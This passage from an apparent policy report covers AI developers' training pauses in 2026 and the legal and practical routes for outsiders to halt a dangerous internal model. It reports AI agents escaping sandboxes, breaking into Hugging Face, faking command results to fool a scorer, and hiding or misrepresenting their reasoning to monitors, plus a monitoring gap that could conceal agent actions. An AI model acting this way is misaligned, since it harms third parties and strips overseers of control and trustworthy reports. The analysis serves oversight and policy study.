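The invented company in the earlier illustration of stopping thresholds would never have paused its flagship training for two weeks, but OpenAI did something close to that. OpenAI may have estimated the loss it was avoiding at far more than the illustration's $100 million, which is plausible for a company that had just watched its agents take over one of its own clusters. The pause may also have cost less than $300 million, because the chips and researchers could do other work. Either or both explanations may be true, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check.

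### The September pause and how it ended

OpenAI called a broader halt after the chatbot incident of 20 September, pausing all training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It used the pause to test its defenses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments.

The agents succeeded often enough to show that the pause was worthwhile. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI reported that the agents had found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of its own services. These let the agents escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and contact other agents they should not have been able to reach. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems.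 Brotli's maintainers released fixed versions after OpenAI reported it, so the pause also benefited people with no connection to OpenAI.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the resumption on 23 October, so for three weeks the public knew about the pause but not that it had ended.

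A pause that ends with a serious search for holes is much better than one that ends on a date chosen in advance. But OpenAI claims only that it found no easy way online that its monitors would have missed. There could still be harder routes, or easy ones that the monitors would have seen. OpenAI considered this good enough to restart, and neither news report mentions anyone outside the company approving the decision. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published their summer review, which included a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. But the review covered the system as it was in July, so it reveals little about the system in October.

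### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic halted its external hacking tests on 23 July. But days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, it insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios. On 31 August it disclosed that it had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company moved 150 engineers, paused some product features and set criteria that teams had to meet before resuming.

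Anthropic's mid-August statement may have been narrowly accurate, because a developer can halt a set of tests without slowing the development of new models. But it would have given an outsider the wrong idea of how worried the company was. Public statements are a poor guide to what a developer has switched off, since they can overstate or understate it.

By 30 November Anthropic had changed its position on slowing down. Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then with its progress on safety and security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purpose was to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei stressed that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one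 had occurred had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because American companies in the AI race are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic used the time for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. The large number of issues also shows how much was open to attack before the delay.

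In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, RogerDearnaley, answered that the company was also moving many researchers from improving its models to safety, which would be a lot to give up for a staged pause. He added that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems that autumn, which would make Anthropic's delay less damaging to its lead. His answer makes a sham unlikely, but how much the pause will slow Anthropic's progress depends on what its chips did during those weeks, which the company has not disclosed.

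Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research that improves the capabilities of later models. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. A company that trained such a model every four months would be unable to use its newest model for this research about 12 percent of the time under the 14-day rule, and 50 to 75 percent of the time under the longer one. Older models would keep helping. The 14-day wait therefore slows research only slightly, but it gives staff time to look for problems before the model starts to influence its successors. Anthropic calls the wait experimental and may lengthen it.

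### A shelved release is not a stopped model

Several entries in the table concern release to customers, which a company decides separately from its own use. On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Three days later, OpenAI resumed internal use of its frontier models. It has not said publicly whether GPT-6.1 Astra was among them, but canceling the model's release would not have prevented its internal use.

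Anthropic had made a similar choice in April with Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that the company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for broad release and gave it to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for weeks. Restricting the release reduced the danger from customers but not the danger from internal deployment.

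By November, staff were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and reserve them for internal use, according to current and former insiders and others close to the companies who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Others wanted the companies to stop training new ones altogether. Some researchers reported that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it for the monitors. If so, a company that kept such a model internal could no longer rely on its main tool for monitoring it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

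AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that holding back releases can make matters worse. It uses AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which an AI system takes over its developer's research and builds a successor with goals of its own. In that story, the time to intervene has passed long before the harm reaches the public. Meanwhile, a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society with less understanding of what is coming. The warning is a good one for models whose main danger is loss of control, but it is weaker for a model whose main danger is that criminals would use it to hack hospitals, because delaying the release does address that problem.

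In November, Anthropic announced a pause in general releases and a delay to the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The word "full" suggests that some staff were still using the model, but this is one of the few cases in which a company has openly limited its own use of a new model before any reported misbehavior.

### How much the halts count for

These companies stopped despite pressure from rivals, investors and customers. OpenAI's two-week pause and the September pause together took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, when the company was trying to finish and release its most important model. The large run stayed on hold even longer. Nobody forced the company to do any of this. The prediction that developers will always find a reason to carry on is wrong, at least for stops of this size.

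The critic's strongest point about the summer is that outsiders were harmed before the companies stepped up their checks. OpenAI broadened its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic looked for breaches of its own after OpenAI disclosed that one. The later record is better. OpenAI's own alert led to the September pause, its researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic reports that no incident prompted its November delay. But embarrassment over the July break-in contributed to these decisions by making both companies more alert, and there is no way to know how long that will last if nothing goes badly wrong for a year.

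Most of the halts were partial, which is a smaller objection than it seems, because a company that has to stop everything will rarely stop at all, and pausing only the risky jobs keeps C low. But outsiders cannot check which jobs the company counted as risky. On 20 July, the day OpenAI described its successful handling of the long-running model, its staff discovered that another model had broken into Hugging Face.

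The record is weakest on how developers decide to restart. In August OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before its large run, and ten days later it went ahead without having first published what evidence would be enough. Anthropic will decide in January whether its own progress is satisfactory. Amodei also promises in his essay that "we would stop" if the company came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he expects to notice if that becomes true, or why he would then stop. Anthropic's halts in 2026 offer some reassurance that it would stop, but little that it would notice if AI could not be built safely, since a company that is mistaken about safety will also be mistaken about when it is safe to resume.

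Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the November delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, after falling below their offering price the week before. One day's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, and the essay announcing it covered much else. If the pattern lasted, it would support the optimist's view, because a listed company could pause without fearing its shareholders' reaction. But an announced pause would also be weaker evidence of sacrifice, since a company might gain from announcing one whether or not it had slowed down much.

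## Who other than the developer could order a stop

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to halt in 2026 and decided for themselves when to restart. To stop a developer that wanted to keep running a dangerous internal model, an outsider would have to know about the model, have the power to halt it, and act before the harm was done.

| Outside party | Would it know about an internal model? | May it order a halt? | How fast could it act? |
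|---|---|---|---|
| California | From summaries every three months and reports of serious incidents | No | Reports due in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same, if the model has a link to the state | No | Reports due in 72 hours |
| Illinois | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | No | Reports due in 72 hours |
| European Commission | Sometimes | It can have a model taken off the market; its power over internal use is in dispute | Probably weeks or longer |
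| Evaluators inside the company | Yes, if they get the promised access | No | They could raise an alarm the same day |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Probably, during an audit | No | After the audit |
| Cloud provider | It knows that its machines are busy, but not with what | It can cut off a customer in some circumstances | Minutes, once it decides |

The US nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down, though it seldom does. None of the three state laws gives anyone a similar power over an AI model.

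### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, whether or not they have been released, and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

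SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party", so a developer owes the public no risk report on a model that only its staff use. A large developer must still publish a framework that covers how it manages the risk of an internal model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it picks, it must also summarize for California's Office of Emergency Services "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks that its own use of these models creates.

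The word "any" limits the clause to assessments that the developer has made, so the clause does not itself require a new one for each model. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internally used models. The schedule is also slow. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If reports are due every three months, a six-week period would include a due date less than half the time.

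Incident reports come sooner, but few events qualify. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only category that requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

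The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. A prosecutor could argue that it fits the deception category, because agents faked the results of their commands during a test of hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and that the episode did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI filed one.

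Even a broader definition might not have helped in time. If the discovery on 27 June had started California's 15-day clock, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the break-in began. A 72-hour limit would have made it due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in, but the office receiving the report could only have reviewed it and passed it on.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, which only California's attorney general can pursue. If OpenAI ignored its commitment to halt development of a Critical model, the state could presumably fine it. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the law gives companies a mild reason to promise less.

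Employees may provide information sooner than any official report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report to the attorney general or a federal authority and have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger. This might have covered an on-call responder who disagreed with the advice of 27 June, but perhaps not a researcher in another team who noticed the message board. The final bill dropped protection for contractors.

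New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions but requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries.

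New York's disclosure requirement appears to give the state little power to stop a dangerous model. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model, in whole or in part" in New York without a current disclosure statement, but the office cannot refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. The act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that runs in Texas for staff in San Francisco.

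The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) resembles New York's law but adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls. But the auditor only checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, then writes a report. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy.

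A yearly audit is slow for this industry. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a developer could train, use and replace three models between audits.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, or SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a model. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress would revive the idea. Both bills concern shutdown capacity, the part of the off-switch argument that needs the least support when a model runs on its developer's own machines.

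### The European Commission

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

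It is less clear whether these rules apply to a model that its developer never put on the market. Parts of the act support the view that they do not. The act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. One recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the legal articles, also states that the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model used in "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, as long as people's rights are not affected.

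The same recital also supports the other side, because if only inessential internal uses are exempt, essential ones may be covered. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to write the code for its products, or to monitor the models it sells, could have trouble calling that use inessential. But a recital can only help to interpret the articles, so it cannot create a duty that they leave out.

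Two further points favor a wide reading of the act. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, everything a provider builds from one large pretraining run counts as a single model. If a company sells one version and keeps a more capable one for its staff, the internal version may therefore fall under the same duties. The argument that the act does not apply is much stronger for a model that comes from a new pretraining run and is never sold.

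In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed EU and US legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. The three states have since ruled out that reading by defining deployment as release to a third party, though they regulate internal use in other clauses. The EU act itself has no equally clear clause.

Even if the wide reading is correct, the Commission's remedies do not fit an internal model well, because it cannot withdraw from the market a model that was never placed there. The closest alternative is to request risk-reducing measures, which it can do only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A pause in internal use might count as such a measure, but the developer would probably contest it. A developer that also sells models in Europe would still have reason to cooperate,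 to protect those sales.

Many developers have accepted duties about internal use without waiting for an answer. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing compliance with the EU AI Act, requires plans and risk reports for internal use, much as the California and New York laws do. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must also assign responsibility for checking that their risk management works, with the results going to the board or a similar body.

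A developer's board can order a stop when regulators cannot. At OpenAI, only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision to carry on, but a board that hears about a model only from the chief executive is unlikely to do so. Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit department that reports directly to the board and tests, among other things, whether logging works and whether warnings reach the right people. Such a department might have told OpenAI's board that one team knew about the agents' message board while the leaders handling incidents did not. Even with such a department, directors meet too rarely to stop a run in progress.

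### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, the companies offered outsiders better access than any of these laws requires. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments. Anthropic would take the first step alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent.

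The evaluators in Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Amodei wanted companies to take enough time over safeguards, with evaluators confirming that they had, and that he was not calling for a halt to training.

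None of these tasks includes stopping a run. An evaluator who saw something like the June incident could argue with the on-call staff, go to senior managers or, if the terms allowed, tell the public. This is still much better than learning about an incident from its victim. Evaluators with access to the company's messages might also have connected the May sighting with the June discovery, since they would not have been loyal to any one team.

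Outside evaluators are in a weak position because they depend on the developer for access. In the summer, OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could study and left its safeguards out of the agreed scope. METR has admitted to omitting some unflattering claims, partly to protect its relationships with companies. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if they had the authority to pause a run, even for an hour. A company could let them use the same stop command as its on-call staff, subject to a quick review. This would cause little disruption unless the evaluator kept pausing flagship training.

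Since the essay, OpenAI has ended its September pause without reporting that any evaluator had approved the restart. In the autumn, METR reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, together with Redwood Research, and parts of Anthropic's risk report. These reviews were useful checks on the companies' claims about themselves, but they covered only past activity and did not control what the companies ran next.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed Amodei's call. But he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports. Withholding them would leave the internal model running and give outsiders less chance to examine it.

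On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor who found a dangerous model could report it, and the board committee could then press for a halt, but the company could ignore both.

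### The landlord

Many developers rent at least some of their computers. Amazon and Google supply computing power to Anthropic, and Microsoft supplies it to OpenAI. These suppliers control the buildings, power and network connections, so they may be the only outsiders who could physically stop a model within minutes.

Cloud providers are badly placed to know when a stop is needed. A provider sees which machines a customer uses, how much power they draw, and how much data they send and receive. It normally does not read the customer's files or the model's output, because customers encrypt much of their data and contracts restrict the provider's access. To the provider, a busy cluster looks much the same whether its agents are fixing bugs or attacking someone. In the July incident, the traffic went to Hugging Face, where AI researchers routinely download models and data, so the destination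 alone would not have looked strange.

Contracts allow a cloud provider to act on suspicion. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else, or could expose it to liability. An AI agent's attack on a third party would seem to be grounds for suspension. But large developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret, and a company that has spent billions on computing power would presumably want protection against sudden suspension.

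A cloud provider has little reason to use a contract clause that lets it cut off a developer. If it cuts off a major customer over a false alarm, it loses rent, risks a lawsuit and frightens its other customers. If it does nothing about a real problem, most of the harm falls on others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in the developers they host. Google competes with Anthropic too, so if Google shut down Anthropic's cluster, it would look like sabotage even if it were justified.

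The provider is more useful when someone else decides to stop the model. If a developer's agents had taken over its cluster's software, the developer could ask the provider to cut the power or the network. If the developer refused, a court could order the provider to do so, but someone would first have to bring a case with enough evidence, which takes time. Neither route exists for a model that runs in its developer's own data center, as Google's and Meta's models often do.

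### Would more disclosure help?

Most proposals focus on what outsiders know. Maheshwari and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in the report that this use is safe. One report would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU code. It would normally cover only the most capable or most dangerous internal model, and information about threats from insiders would go mainly to regulators in confidence.

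*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. It also discusses how to limit the risks of disclosure. For instance, a detailed account of a company's monitoring could help an attacker, and possibly a model that reads about it.

The obvious objection is that required reports arrive too late to stop an incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had administrator-level access within 13 hours, before a report due in 72 hours or a summary due in three months would have arrived.

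Disclosure can still affect the company's own decision, because a developer that expects others to find out has more to lose by carrying on. In the stopping threshold, disclosure raises L, the loss that stopping would avoid. The table below uses the same invented company as before, which would lose $100 million from a real problem, and assumes it is certain to pay the added cost if it ignores a real warning.

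| Added cost of ignoring a real warning | Threshold for pausing one test for a day | Threshold for halting flagship training for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 300% |
| California's maximum fine, $1 million | 0.2% | 297% |
| Lawsuits and lost customers, $200 million | 0.07% | 100% |
| A fine of 3% of a $20 billion turnover | 0.03% | 43% |

State fines make almost no difference to whether a developer halts training. Angry customers or a European fine would matter far more, but only the largest penalty would make a long halt of flagship training worthwhile on anything short of certainty. The reply to the objection therefore holds only if disclosure leads to a large cost. The state laws make that less likely by keeping incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential, so customers and investors may never see them.

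Reporting duties can also discourage a company from looking closely for incidents, since California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers one. New York's standard is better because its reporting period can begin once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody has formally declared one. Stronger protection for employees who speak up would also help counter this incentive.

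### Proposals for a power to stop

Amodei has argued that transparency laws are no longer enough. In June 2026 he called for mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency able to block or pull models that pose an unacceptable risk. He compared this with the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. According to thezvi, Amodei presents the principles for legislation in his November essay as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws.

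An inspection just before a model is released would come too late for most of the cases this report covers. Two of the four dangers on Amodei's list, loss of control and automated research, can arise while the model is still in internal use. To cover them, an agency would need to inspect a model before the developer's own staff began using it widely.

Stix and colleagues found precedents in the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which include limits on who may have internal access and what they may do with these materials. They recommend that AI companies write a safety document before internal use begins, share key information with government agencies, and agree with governments in advance on emergency procedures.

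Speed would remain a problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. An agency that had to gather evidence, consult lawyers and hear the company's objections could not stop a three-day attack. But it could set the conditions for restarting, when the harm is no longer growing by the hour and the company most wants to get back to work. In 2026 the developers set those conditions themselves every time.
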